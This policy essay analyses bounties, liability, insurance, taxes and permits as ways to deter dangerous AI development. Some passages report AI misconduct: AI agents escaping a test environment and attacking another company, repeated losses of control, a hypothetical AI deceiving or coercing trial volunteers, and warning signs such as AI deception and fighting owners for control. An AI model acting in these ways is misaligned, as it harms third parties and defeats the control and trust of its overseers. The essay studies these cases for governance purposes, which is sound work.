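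Star researchers may contribute less than their pay suggests. Sanders and Schneier argue that science depends on teams, and cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011 in which papers by larger groups consistently had more influence. If they are right, a company that kept its stars but lost the engineers who run its experiments would slow down a great deal.

People who worry about extinction are also likely to leave early, since they have a moral reason to go as well as a financial one. Their departure would change how the remaining team behaves. If 40 per cent of researchers left and each remaining researcher's work became twice as dangerous, because nobody was left to insist on safety tests, the total danger would rise by 20 per cent. There is no evidence on whether the real effect would be close to that large. It would be smallest under a law that stopped whole projects, because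 then it wouldn't matter who had wanted to stay.

### Whether companies could refill the jobs

The number of researchers who quit overstates the law's effect if others replace them. For example, if 1,000 researchers leave and their employers replace 600, the field shrinks by only 400. Moretti and Wilson similarly argue that if employers need a fixed number of scientists, a tax will raise pay and leave the number of scientists almost unchanged.

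In the short run, companies could recruit from universities and neighbouring fields. Younger academics were already moving to industry at nearly twice the overall rate. But a company can't openly advertise an illegal job, and everyone it interviews learns about the project. New recruits would also face the same fines as the people they replaced, without the shares and loyalties that kept the old staff in place. Companies would therefore find it much harder to replace staff in a country that enforced the law than in one that only taxed the work.

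Over a longer period, the supply of researchers depends on students. Extinction Bounties relies heavily on talented teenagers seeing the fine and choosing another career. Its argument is most convincing here, because people who have not yet specialised have the most alternatives and the least to give up. Yet the effect would take years to reach the laboratories and would be limited to the country with the fine. The Carnegie Endowment found that 57 per cent of the NeurIPS researchers had taken their first degree in China, against 13 per cent in the United States, and that 69 per cent of those with Chinese degrees now worked in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022. Most students in China would not consider an American fine when choosing a career.

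Paying researchers to leave would work on the same choice from the other side, by raising what they can earn elsewhere.

### When AI does the research

These calculations count researchers, which is becoming a worse measure of how much research gets done. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic found that AI was already speeding up the company's research. In the example where half the researchers emigrate and half quit, the number worldwide falls from 10,000 to 7,000. If AI then made each researcher 43 per cent more productive, the remaining 7,000 would do as much research as the original 10,000. If productivity doubled every year, that gain would take about six months.

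A six-month delay could still be valuable if others used it to make AI safer. But lawmakers couldn't repeat it by driving out another 3,000 people each time AI improved. A project that needs only a few people also has fewer potential informants and can afford to pay each of them more.

A fine could still stop a project by persuading a few particular people to quit, even if it hardly changed the number of researchers in the world. Somebody has to decide what to train and get the chips, and if AI takes over most other tasks, a project may depend on a handful of people with the authority or knowledge to do this. But they would be among the richest and most committed people in the industry, so they would be the hardest to deter with a fine of $1 million.

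## Legal limits at home and enforcement abroad

An American legislature could pay people for reporting forbidden training runs without much legal difficulty, as the SEC's whistleblower programme shows. Letting informants sue offenders themselves is more contentious. Defendants in several recent False Claims Act cases have argued that the Constitution forbids such private suits.

### Whether hunters could bring their own cases

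The leading case began in 2019, when a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, accused her employer and related companies of sending false diagnosis codes to Medicare. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it, becoming the first judge to hold that the False Claims Act's private suits are unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025), Mizelle objected that Zafirov was choosing whom to sue on the government's behalf although nobody had appointed her.

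The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026 in *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). It held that only someone in a continuing position needs an official appointment. An informant's role lasts for one case, pays only if the case succeeds, and can't be taken over by anyone else. That reasoning would cover an engineer who exposes her employer once, but it fits less well with a professional bounty hunter whom the state registers, pays a regular fee and gives lasting access to data.

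The court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge, both about whether private suits take power away from the President. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that every appeals court that has considered the question has upheld the suits, but that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in reviewing the question. A Johnson & Johnson subsidiary raised the same objections to the $1.6 billion judgment against it, but that appeal has gone to mediation.

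The best argument for allowing private suits is that the government can end them. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's Covid vaccine, and lost her job on the day she reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. She sued in 2021. The Justice Department first declined to join the case, then intervened to have it dismissed, arguing that it was weak, burdensome and contrary to public-health policy. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2026, in an opinion by Judge Willett (2026). The Fourth Circuit approved another dismissal at the government's request on 1 December (Briseño, 2026, *4th Circ. Backs DOJ Move To End Defense Parts FCA Suit*).

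A government that wanted an American company to lead in AI could use the same power to end a bounty suit against that company. Lawmakers could take the power away, but this would strengthen the argument that bounty hunters are doing the President's job.

The President's powers don't limit what a state can allow under its own law. In 2021 Texas let almost anyone sue people who performed or assisted most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and collect at least $10,000. Hardly anyone sued, but abortions in the state fell by roughly half within a month, and many women travelled to other states instead. A Texas judge later dismissed one of the few suits because the plaintiff had suffered no harm himself. The threat of lawsuits worked partly because clinics operate openly, whereas a secret AI laboratory would not.

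Private citizens can't prosecute federal crimes, so a bounty hunter's case in federal court would have to be civil, with a lower standard of proof. Even a specialist federal court might need a jury, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the SEC can't impose civil penalties for fraud without offering the defendant a jury trial.

The website's plan to jail people who can't pay would also face a legal obstacle. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a judge can't send someone to prison for an unpaid fine without first asking whether they made a genuine effort to pay. If they did, the judge must consider other punishments.

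A ban on publishing research would also raise free speech questions. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the publication of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the issue (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A ban on training runs would largely avoid this problem.

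### How large a fine courts would accept

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and since 2019 the Supreme Court has applied that limit to the states as well. A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the seriousness of the offence. In 1998 the Court ruled in favour of Hosep Bajakajian, who had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The government couldn't keep all of it because the money was lawful and failing to declare it did little harm.

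A university that forgot to renew its training licence could make a similar argument. A company that knowingly trained a banned model would have a weaker one, because judges give weight to the legislature's view of how serious an offence is. Judges have also accepted fines far larger than the measurable loss. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit upheld penalties of about $1.18 million under the False Claims Act, although the government had lost only $755.54. A private informant had brought that case without the government's help, but the court still treated the penalties as a fine subject to the Eighth Amendment.

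Daily fines have had less attention. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court considered fines of $841,200 against a motel company that had failed to carry compulsory insurance for its workers. It told the lower courts to judge each day's fine separately and to consider whether the company could pay. Under that approach, a court might uphold a fine of $1 million a day against a large AI company, but an engineer with $300,000 in savings would have a strong objection to the same fine. If a court counted her insurance as part of her ability to pay, requiring her to carry it would make the fine easier to defend.

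The enacted AI laws set much smaller penalties for companies in the United States, though not in Europe:

| Law or proposal | Who pays | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
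| Extinction Bounties | Each person involved | $1 million, possibly every day |

If a thousand employees each owed $1 million, the total would be $1 billion, a thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation. That total would be less unusual under the European law, where a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, but making employees pay it would still be new. None of these laws provides payments to informants, and only the attorney general of each state can enforce the two American laws.

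A European legislature might approach extinction bounties quite differently. In Germany, for example, private people can prosecute only minor offences, such as insult or trespass, and public prosecutors must normally pursue serious crimes when they have enough evidence. An informant would therefore have less need to bring a case. Paying informants would be a smaller change than letting them prosecute, although EU law requires countries only to protect informants, not to reward them.

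German courts also adjust criminal fines to income. A judge sets a number of daily units, usually up to 360, based on the seriousness of the offence, and sets the value of each unit, up to €30,000, based on the offender's net daily income. For a sentence of 180 units, an engineer who takes home €500 a day would pay €90,000 and a chief executive who takes home €20,000 a day would pay €3.6 million. This would solve the problem that a flat fine can ruin an intern while having little effect on a founder. But the maximum for one offence, €10.8 million, is too little to deter someone who expects to make a billion.

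### A treaty that covers everyone

No national law would be enough, because researchers could continue their work abroad. In *Making It Global*, Extinction Bounties favors a global treaty in which countries agree on which activities to forbid. Almost every country with enough chips and skilled researchers to develop dangerous AI would have to join. Trials would stay in local courts, but anyone in the world could gather evidence. A bounty hunter in Toronto with records from a laboratory in Beijing would have to convince a Chinese court and then rely on it to make the offender pay.

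Local trials matter because courts don't usually collect another country's fines. In the 1890s the Privy Council, then the highest court for most of the British Empire, said this rule applies even when an informer, rather than the state, sues for the penalty. So a bounty hunter couldn't sue for the bounty in a foreign court as if it were an ordinary debt. EU countries have agreed to collect one another's fines, but the country that collects the money normally keeps it. A bounty treaty would need a different rule for the hunter to be paid.

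State-run projects would be the hardest to punish. A government that fined its own laboratory would lose only the informant's reward, because the rest of the fine would go back to the government. It would also control the court and the police, and could arrest the informant.

Recent proposals for a halt to advanced AI therefore rely mainly on inspection. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have the United States and China lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Each country would set its own penalties for illegal research.

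The draft agreement promises informants "protections, incentives, and assistance", cancels any contract that would keep them quiet and offers asylum to them and their families. It doesn't specify a reward or let informants sue. Their evidence could lead to an inspection within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's executive council approved the inspection by consensus. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

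Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, comes closer to proposing a bounty. He lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a research ban, puts whistleblowers first for finding secret projects, and suggests the SEC's rewards as a model. He also explains why chip inspections aren't enough. Around half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, but the people using such a cluster would know about it.

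It is uncertain how well informants would work against a government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblower programmes as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance. They think such programmes could start sooner than most of the technical checks, but that their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

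Informants abroad may need protection more than money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that money could have been the only motive in just one case, and that well over half of the whistleblowers faced retaliation. A scientist in a secret military project might also fear prison, or harm to her parents. A $10 million bounty would do little for her if she couldn't leave the country, so asylum for her family might help her more than a larger reward.

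### A coalition without China

If a global treaty proves too difficult, Extinction Bounties suggests a smaller group, perhaps the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members could recognise one another's verdicts and freeze a convicted person's property anywhere in the group. A convicted person living outside the group would lose only the property they kept inside it. Members could also agree to let bounty hunters sue their state-run laboratories, but they couldn't waive another government's immunity.

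The suggested list leaves out China, where more AI researchers work than in any other country. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they expected the next competitor to take a couple of years to catch up. By that reasoning, a coalition of six rich democracies would delay AI development much less than an agreement between the United States and China alone.

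The coalition's main strength would be its control over equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three firms make nearly all of the specialised memory. But Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and Taiwan isn't on the website's list either. The coalition would need Taiwan's help to cut off chip supplies to uninsured private laboratories abroad, which it could then do without a trial.

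### One superpower acting alone

Extinction Bounties also describes how the United States could act without other governments' consent. It could claim authority over anyone who operates in the country or does business with Americans, and fine them wherever the offence took place. The government would still need banks, chip suppliers and border officials to carry out its orders.

The website compares this with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 American law against bribing foreign officials. Foreign companies that sell shares on American exchanges have paid very large sums to settle cases under the Act, because they want to keep access to American investors. But they chose to come under American law by listing there. In 2018 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors couldn't use a conspiracy charge to extend the Act to a British executive who had worked abroad for a French company, unless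 he had acted as an agent of an American one. A researcher in Shenzhen whose employer had no American business would be even harder to prosecute.

Bribery is also illegal in most of the countries where it happens, and from 1997 other rich countries agreed to pass laws similar to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. A foreign government, by contrast, might see a frontier AI laboratory as a national achievement. Enforcement of the Act isn't guaranteed in the United States either. President Trump paused new cases in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed them four months later under narrower guidelines.

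Export controls are a better comparison because they don't depend on bringing anyone to court. In 2018 the United States barred its companies from selling parts to ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese telecoms firm that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. It then agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. The United States could collect that money because ZTE depended on American parts.

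The same approach could force a foreign AI company to pay a bounty as long as the company depended on American technology. That dependence is shrinking because China has begun to make its own AI chips. Each time the United States used the threat, other countries would have another reason to find new suppliers.

The United States has similar power over banks because it controls access to the dollar. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions. A foreign bank might therefore close a convicted researcher's account to protect its business. Closing the account would hurt the researcher, but the hunter would get no money unless the bank held property that an American court could seize.

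American law makes some exceptions to foreign governments' immunity. People can sue a foreign state over certain commercial activities, which might include a state-owned company's sale of AI services but probably not a military laboratory's work. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the main immunity statute did not protect a Turkish state-owned bank from criminal charges, though it left open whether older legal principles might protect it. Only a public prosecutor could bring such charges, but a bounty hunter could supply the evidence.

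Congress could create an exception to foreign sovereign immunity for dangerous AI, as it did for state-sponsored terrorism. American courts have since awarded terrorism victims tens of billions of dollars against Iran, most of which remains unpaid. In 2015 Congress set up a fund to cover part of these awards, using money from penalties such as the one BNP Paribas paid. A similar fund could pay informants who exposed foreign government AI projects, but the governments responsible would still lose nothing.

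### The risk of war

Extinction Bounties calls unilateral enforcement "risky" but argues that it is very unlikely to cause armed conflict, because it would affect only a few thousand top researchers. A past sanctions case gives this some support. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. China detained two Canadians within days and held them for almost three years. The dispute badly damaged relations but did not lead to armed conflict.

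Enforcement abroad can be dangerous even if it affects few people. Iran's nuclear programme depended on a small group of scientists, and Israel killed several of them when it attacked the country in June 2025. Governments care about such people because of what they can build. If China came to see advanced AI as essential to its defence, it could treat the arrest or bankruptcy of its leading researchers as an attack on its security.

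The greater risk is what the enforcing country would do after a fine failed. Scher and colleagues expect members of their agreement to begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and possibly then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. A government that believed the next model could kill everyone would find it hard to accept an unpaid fine and leave the project alone. The website's prediction is therefore most plausible if the enforcing government doubts the danger that the fines are meant to prevent.

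### Hunters who use force

The 2023 LessWrong post suggested that large bounties could lead people to bring outsiders into the enforcing state and extort the money from them, which would amount to kidnapping for profit. Its joking example was someone from Massachusetts who might not be safe on a winter holiday.

American courts don't reliably stop bounty hunters from abducting suspects abroad. In 1990 Mexicans working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration abducted a doctor, Humberto Álvarez Machaín, from Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. The agency had offered a $50,000 reward plus expenses. The Supreme Court ruled two years later that he could still be tried despite the abduction, and a judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence. An extinction bounty of $10 million would be 200 times as large, and the hunters wouldn't answer to any agency.

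A careful bounty hunter could avoid violence by luring a researcher to the enforcing country with a fake conference or job interview. Others might threaten a researcher's family or break into a laboratory's computers. An intruder looking for proof of a forbidden model could also steal the model and sell it, spreading the danger the law was meant to contain.

Extinction Bounties states that its examples are not invitations to "engage in private policing or unlawful conduct". The statute would need the same limit. It could deny the bounty to anyone who used force, threats or deception to bring a person within the court's jurisdiction, and make them liable for that person's losses. It could also require the court to release the defendant and let them go home, so that an accomplice couldn't claim the reward instead. Police could still run the undercover operations that Scher suggests for catching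 people willing to join a secret project, because a judge or senior officer could supervise those operations.

### Drafting and testing the law

In *Next Steps*, Extinction Bounties proposes model laws, treaty clauses and smaller-scale trials before anyone applies the scheme to AI. A model law for the United States should let a public agency take over the bounty hunters' cases and pay the same rewards if the Supreme Court strikes down private suits. Without such a clause, one ruling could deny rewards to informants who had already risked their careers.

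The website recommends pilots in areas with clear legal boundaries, measurable harm and known gaps in enforcement, perhaps in a single state or industry. Illegal waste dumping would fit. Officials could choose 40 districts, offer bounties in a random half, and compare the two groups after a year.

The pilot would need a measure of dumping that didn't depend on bounty hunters' reports, to avoid the kind of uncertainty that surrounds New York's idling programme. Inspectors could provide one by visiting randomly chosen sites in both groups. If 20 per cent of sites broke the law without bounties and 15 per cent with them, officials would need about 900 visits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if sites in the same district tended to behave alike.

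Officials would also have to look for hush payments, perhaps by staging violations. They could set up 50 companies that appeared to dump waste, leave evidence where hunters would find it, and count how many hunters went to court and how many offered to keep quiet for a price. They could also set up innocent companies that looked slightly suspicious, to measure how often hunters made false accusations.

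The officials should record how long each case took, what it cost, whether the hunter received the full bounty and whether offenders moved to districts without bounties. Two neighbouring countries could test enforcement across a border by agreeing to collect each other's fines and checking how much money reached hunters on the other side.

A waste pilot couldn't show whether AI engineers would inform on a project they believed in. A closer test would reward employees who report safety incidents that their companies have hidden from regulators. New York will soon require large developers to disclose such incidents within 72 hours. Auditors could later search the companies' records for incidents that nobody had reported, to estimate what share the rewards had exposed. The results would be rough because there are only a handful of large developers, but they would come from the people an extinction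 bounty would have to persuade.

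## How the scheme compares with liability, taxes, prizes and payments to stop

Governments have other ways to make dangerous AI work less attractive. To compare them with an extinction bounty, imagine a laboratory with 1,000 employees and $20 billion in assets. It wants to train a model that would earn it $1 billion in profit but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $82 billion, so the world would be much better off without the training run. The model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident, such as a cyberattack that does $100 million of damage to other companies.

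Suppose an extinction bounty law forbids the run and fines each employee $1 million. Together they would owe $1 billion, which would wipe out the profit only if conviction were certain. If the chance of conviction were 50 per cent, the fines would have to cover more than two days at the website's daily rate. The fines can apply before anyone is hurt, but only if someone proves that the run took place.

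### Damages for harm already done

In an ordinary lawsuit, the laboratory would pay only for harm that had already happened. A 10 per cent chance of a $100 million accident would give it an expected bill of $10 million, or 1 per cent of its profit. The risk of extinction would add nothing, because nobody would be left to sue. The risk of killing a million people would add little, because the laboratory could pay only $20 billion of the $10 trillion in damages.

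Victims would also have to prove that the laboratory had been careless. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that they would need to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that courts don't count "not building the system" as one. He would apply strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. He points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way.

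### Making near misses expensive

Strict liability still doesn't cover extinction, so Weil would add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual loss. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. A system that would do that might have done something far worse, so Weil would make the company pay for having risked a catastrophe as well as for the illnesses.

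He gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one victim would receive:

S = N · (C₁/C₂) · (E₁/E₂).

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, which is $82 billion for the imagined laboratory. C₁ is the victim's actual loss, and C₂ is the total loss the laboratory should have expected to cause to people who could sue. E₁ measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. E₂ is the average of this measure across all the injuries a court could compensate.

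The laboratory can have only one kind of accident, so E₁ and E₂ are equal and cancel out. C₂ is $10 million, a tenth of $100 million. If the accident happens, C₁ is $100 million, and the punitive damages are ten times N, or $820 billion. Hanson's rule for fines gives the same figure when courts convict one offender in ten, because both formulas divide the harm by the chance of having to pay for it.

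The laboratory can't pay $820 billion, but the threat of losing its $20 billion may be enough to deter it. A 10 per cent chance of bankruptcy costs it $2 billion on average, twice the $1 billion profit from the run. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $200 million and the laboratory would go ahead. With these figures, the plan works only if that chance is above 5 per cent.

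Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that punitive damages would do little about dangers that are unlikely to produce a "warning shot", a smaller accident that reveals the problem. He has also conceded that companies might prevent these smaller accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He addresses this with the two E terms, which reduce the award for injuries that have little to do with the larger danger.

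A court would also need a figure for N. Weil suggests that experts could list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that it is capable of each one and the chance that it would act on that capability. If those chances were 1 per cent and one in 10,000, the risk of a catastrophe happening that way would be one in a million. A jury would then have to choose between experts who disagreed, which it would not have to do under an extinction bounty law.

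American law would have to change before courts could use the formula. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes.

Hanson has a simpler formula. In *Foom Liability*, he considers a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which an AI improves itself very quickly, hides what it is doing and kills everyone. So many things have to happen in this scenario that Hanson expects many near misses for every disaster. He would set the damages, D, at

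D = (A + H) · X^k.

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose the amounts A and X. The exponent, k, counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven are behaviors of the AI: improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceiving people, greatly changing its values, fighting its owners for control, and stealing other people's property. The eighth is negligent monitoring by its owners.

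Suppose A is $10 million and X is 3. If the imagined laboratory's accident showed none of the signs, it would owe $110 million. With four signs it would owe $8.9 billion, and with all eight about $722 billion. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, the expected bill with four signs is $891 million, just too little to stop the run. Five signs would bankrupt the laboratory, so it would give up the run.

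A jury would find it easier to count warning signs than to estimate the probability of extinction. But under the formula, petty theft by an AI counts as much as a fight for control, and each extra sign triples the damages, so lawyers would contest every one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting that AI will kill everyone, said the plan might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. That would give people less reason to stage an accident.

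### Adding insurance

Weil would let a company train an advanced model only if it had liability insurance, and would require more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A LessWrong reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion in damages.

If the imagined laboratory needed $80 billion of cover, and punitive damages after an accident would use all of it, the premium would be at least $8 billion. The laboratory would have to pay eight times its profit before it could start. Even if the chance of an accident were only 2 per cent, the premium would be $1.6 billion, which is still more than the profit. Insurance therefore lets punitive damages deter projects with a much lower chance of an accident, provided that insurers can supply that much cover.

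Insurance doesn't help without liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) pointed out to a California policy group. If nobody can sue the laboratory, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to monitor the laboratory.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes limiting what a developer can owe, so that insurers can afford to cover it. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power. In the United States, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion and the government covers the rest, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The private money comes to about a sixth of $82 billion. A limit at that level would help the victims of most accidents but leave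 out most of the extinction risk that Weil wants developers to pay for.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because they did little to improve cybersecurity. Insurers had poor data on attacks and used questionnaires to judge their clients' security. They mostly set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so companies saved little by improving their security. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been missing, in case a victim used the record in court.

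Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since learned to scan their clients' systems continuously. He also points to nuclear insurers, who by the 1970s expected one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate turned out to be roughly right, whereas the estimate in the latest government report at the time was one per 20,000 years.

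Nuclear insurers had a commercial reason to estimate the risk of reactor accidents correctly because they had to pay for them. No insurer would pay for extinction, so none has that reason to estimate its risk correctly. Punitive damages would give insurers a reason, but only for the kinds of danger that also cause smaller accidents.

### California's case against OpenAI

An early test of liability after a near miss is now before a California court. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face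 contacted it. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The first reports suggested that little of value had been taken. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), for example, described the data as answers to a hacking test. This is the kind of case Weil has in mind, where a company does limited damage but reveals a much larger danger.

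California argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning a threat to the community at large. However, the state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from misconduct, rather than put a price on the danger. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court found that both named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000, so the court orders could matter far more.

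Both liability formulas would produce larger sums. If the tests had carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, Weil's N would be $82 million, regardless of what the stolen data were worth. Under Hanson's formula, a court that accepted the state's account might find at least three warning signs: the AI was acting as an agent, it used stolen credentials, and its owner monitored it badly. OpenAI would then owe at least $270 million, using the amounts from earlier.

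An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other companies' systems. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

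Liability also has an advantage over bounties in cases like this one, because a victim such as Hugging Face already has a reason to come forward and nobody needs to pay a hunter to find the offence. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, a judge can find fault without knowing how its software works.

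But Hugging Face could report only the attack it had noticed. OpenAI has the records of the other incidents, and the state accuses it of refusing to share the details. A reward might help here by giving an employee with those records a reason to bring them to court.

### Taxing the run

A tax on training would apply before any accident. In the example, any tax above $1 billion would stop the run, and a tax of $82 billion would match the expected harm. The laboratory would pay the government without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

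A tax based on risk would also let safer work continue. Suppose a more careful laboratory could train the same model with a one-in-200-million chance of extinction. The expected harm would be $410 million, so the laboratory could pay a tax of that amount and still keep $590 million of its profit. A flat ban on such models would stop both laboratories.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among the costs that AI imposes on others. They see practical advantages in a tax because companies already know how to file returns and governments already know how to audit them. The US Congress can also pass some tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes in the Senate. The revenue could pay for inspectors. But current American proposals have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies to start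 a public wealth fund, and Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

The government cannot measure a risk of extinction, so it would have to tax something easier to count, such as computing power. To collect $1 billion from a training run of 10^26 operations, it would have to charge $1 for every 10^17 operations. If the laboratory then found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the operations, it would owe only $100 million and would go ahead with the training.

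A tax on computing operations even encourages more efficient training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions such a tax as a way to penalize inefficiency. That makes sense if a government wants to save electricity, but more efficient training is part of the problem if it fears powerful models.

In a related proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that the government act as the insurer of last resort for AI disasters. The fees the government collected would go back to the industry as funding for safety research, with a matching scheme to help decide which projects get the money. For laboratories, the fee would work like a tax. The insurance would be worthless after human extinction, because neither the government nor the laboratories could pay.

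A laboratory that hid a training run would pay no tax on it, so the government would still need informants. The US tax agency could extend its rewards for tips to cover secret training. This would be close to an extinction bounty, except that the offence would be unpaid tax.

### Selling permits

A government could instead decide how much training to allow and sell permits for it. Suppose five laboratories like the one in the example each want to train a model, and the government sells only two permits. The two laboratories that expect the most profit will outbid the others. The total risk falls from about five in a million to two in a million, which reduces the expected harm by $246 billion.

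Bidding for permits doesn't favour safer laboratories, because a laboratory that skips its safety tests has lower costs and can afford to offer more. If a single training run does $82 billion of expected harm for $1 billion of profit, the right number of permits is zero, which amounts to a ban.

The most detailed permit plan is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries limit their total production of robots and computing power, and companies bid for tradable permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this plan as a tax on capital combined with a payment to every citizen. It adds that the plan would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies must buy permits before they build anything.

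The limits in the scenario slow growth but still let production grow fourfold each year, or 64-fold in three years, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong. The reviewer expects the division of permits between countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. An extinction bounty treaty would avoid that argument if it banned the same work everywhere, but countries would still have to agree on the ban.

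### Why nobody can bet on extinction

Markets can sometimes put a price on a danger that experts disagree about. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 after a large cyberattack sells for eight cents, traders think the chance of an attack is about 8 per cent.

A prediction market can't measure the risk of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless to its holder, who would be dead when the payment fell due. Its price would be close to zero whatever the risk, because even someone who thought extinction had a 50 per cent chance would pay nothing for it, and someone who thought extinction impossible would sell it for a cent.

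Reversing the contract so that it pays $1 in 2050 if humanity survives doesn't help, because it would then pay in every future in which anyone could spend the money. A buyer would value it almost like a safe government bond, whether or not they feared extinction.

Catastrophe bonds have the same limitation. They pay extra interest because investors could lose their money in a disaster. In an extinction, investors would lose everything whether or not they held the bond, so they would cover that risk for almost no extra interest, and no victim would survive to receive the payout.

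One substitute is to bet on smaller events that would make extinction more likely. The imagined laboratory could issue a $1 billion bond that pays victims if it causes an accident costing at least $100 million. At a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, investors would want about $100 million a year in extra interest. If better safeguards cut the chance to 2 per cent, the extra interest would fall to about $20 million. The laboratory would save $80 million a year, but that is not enough to make it give up a $1 billion profit. Like Weil's punitive damages, the bond does nothing about dangers that give no warning.

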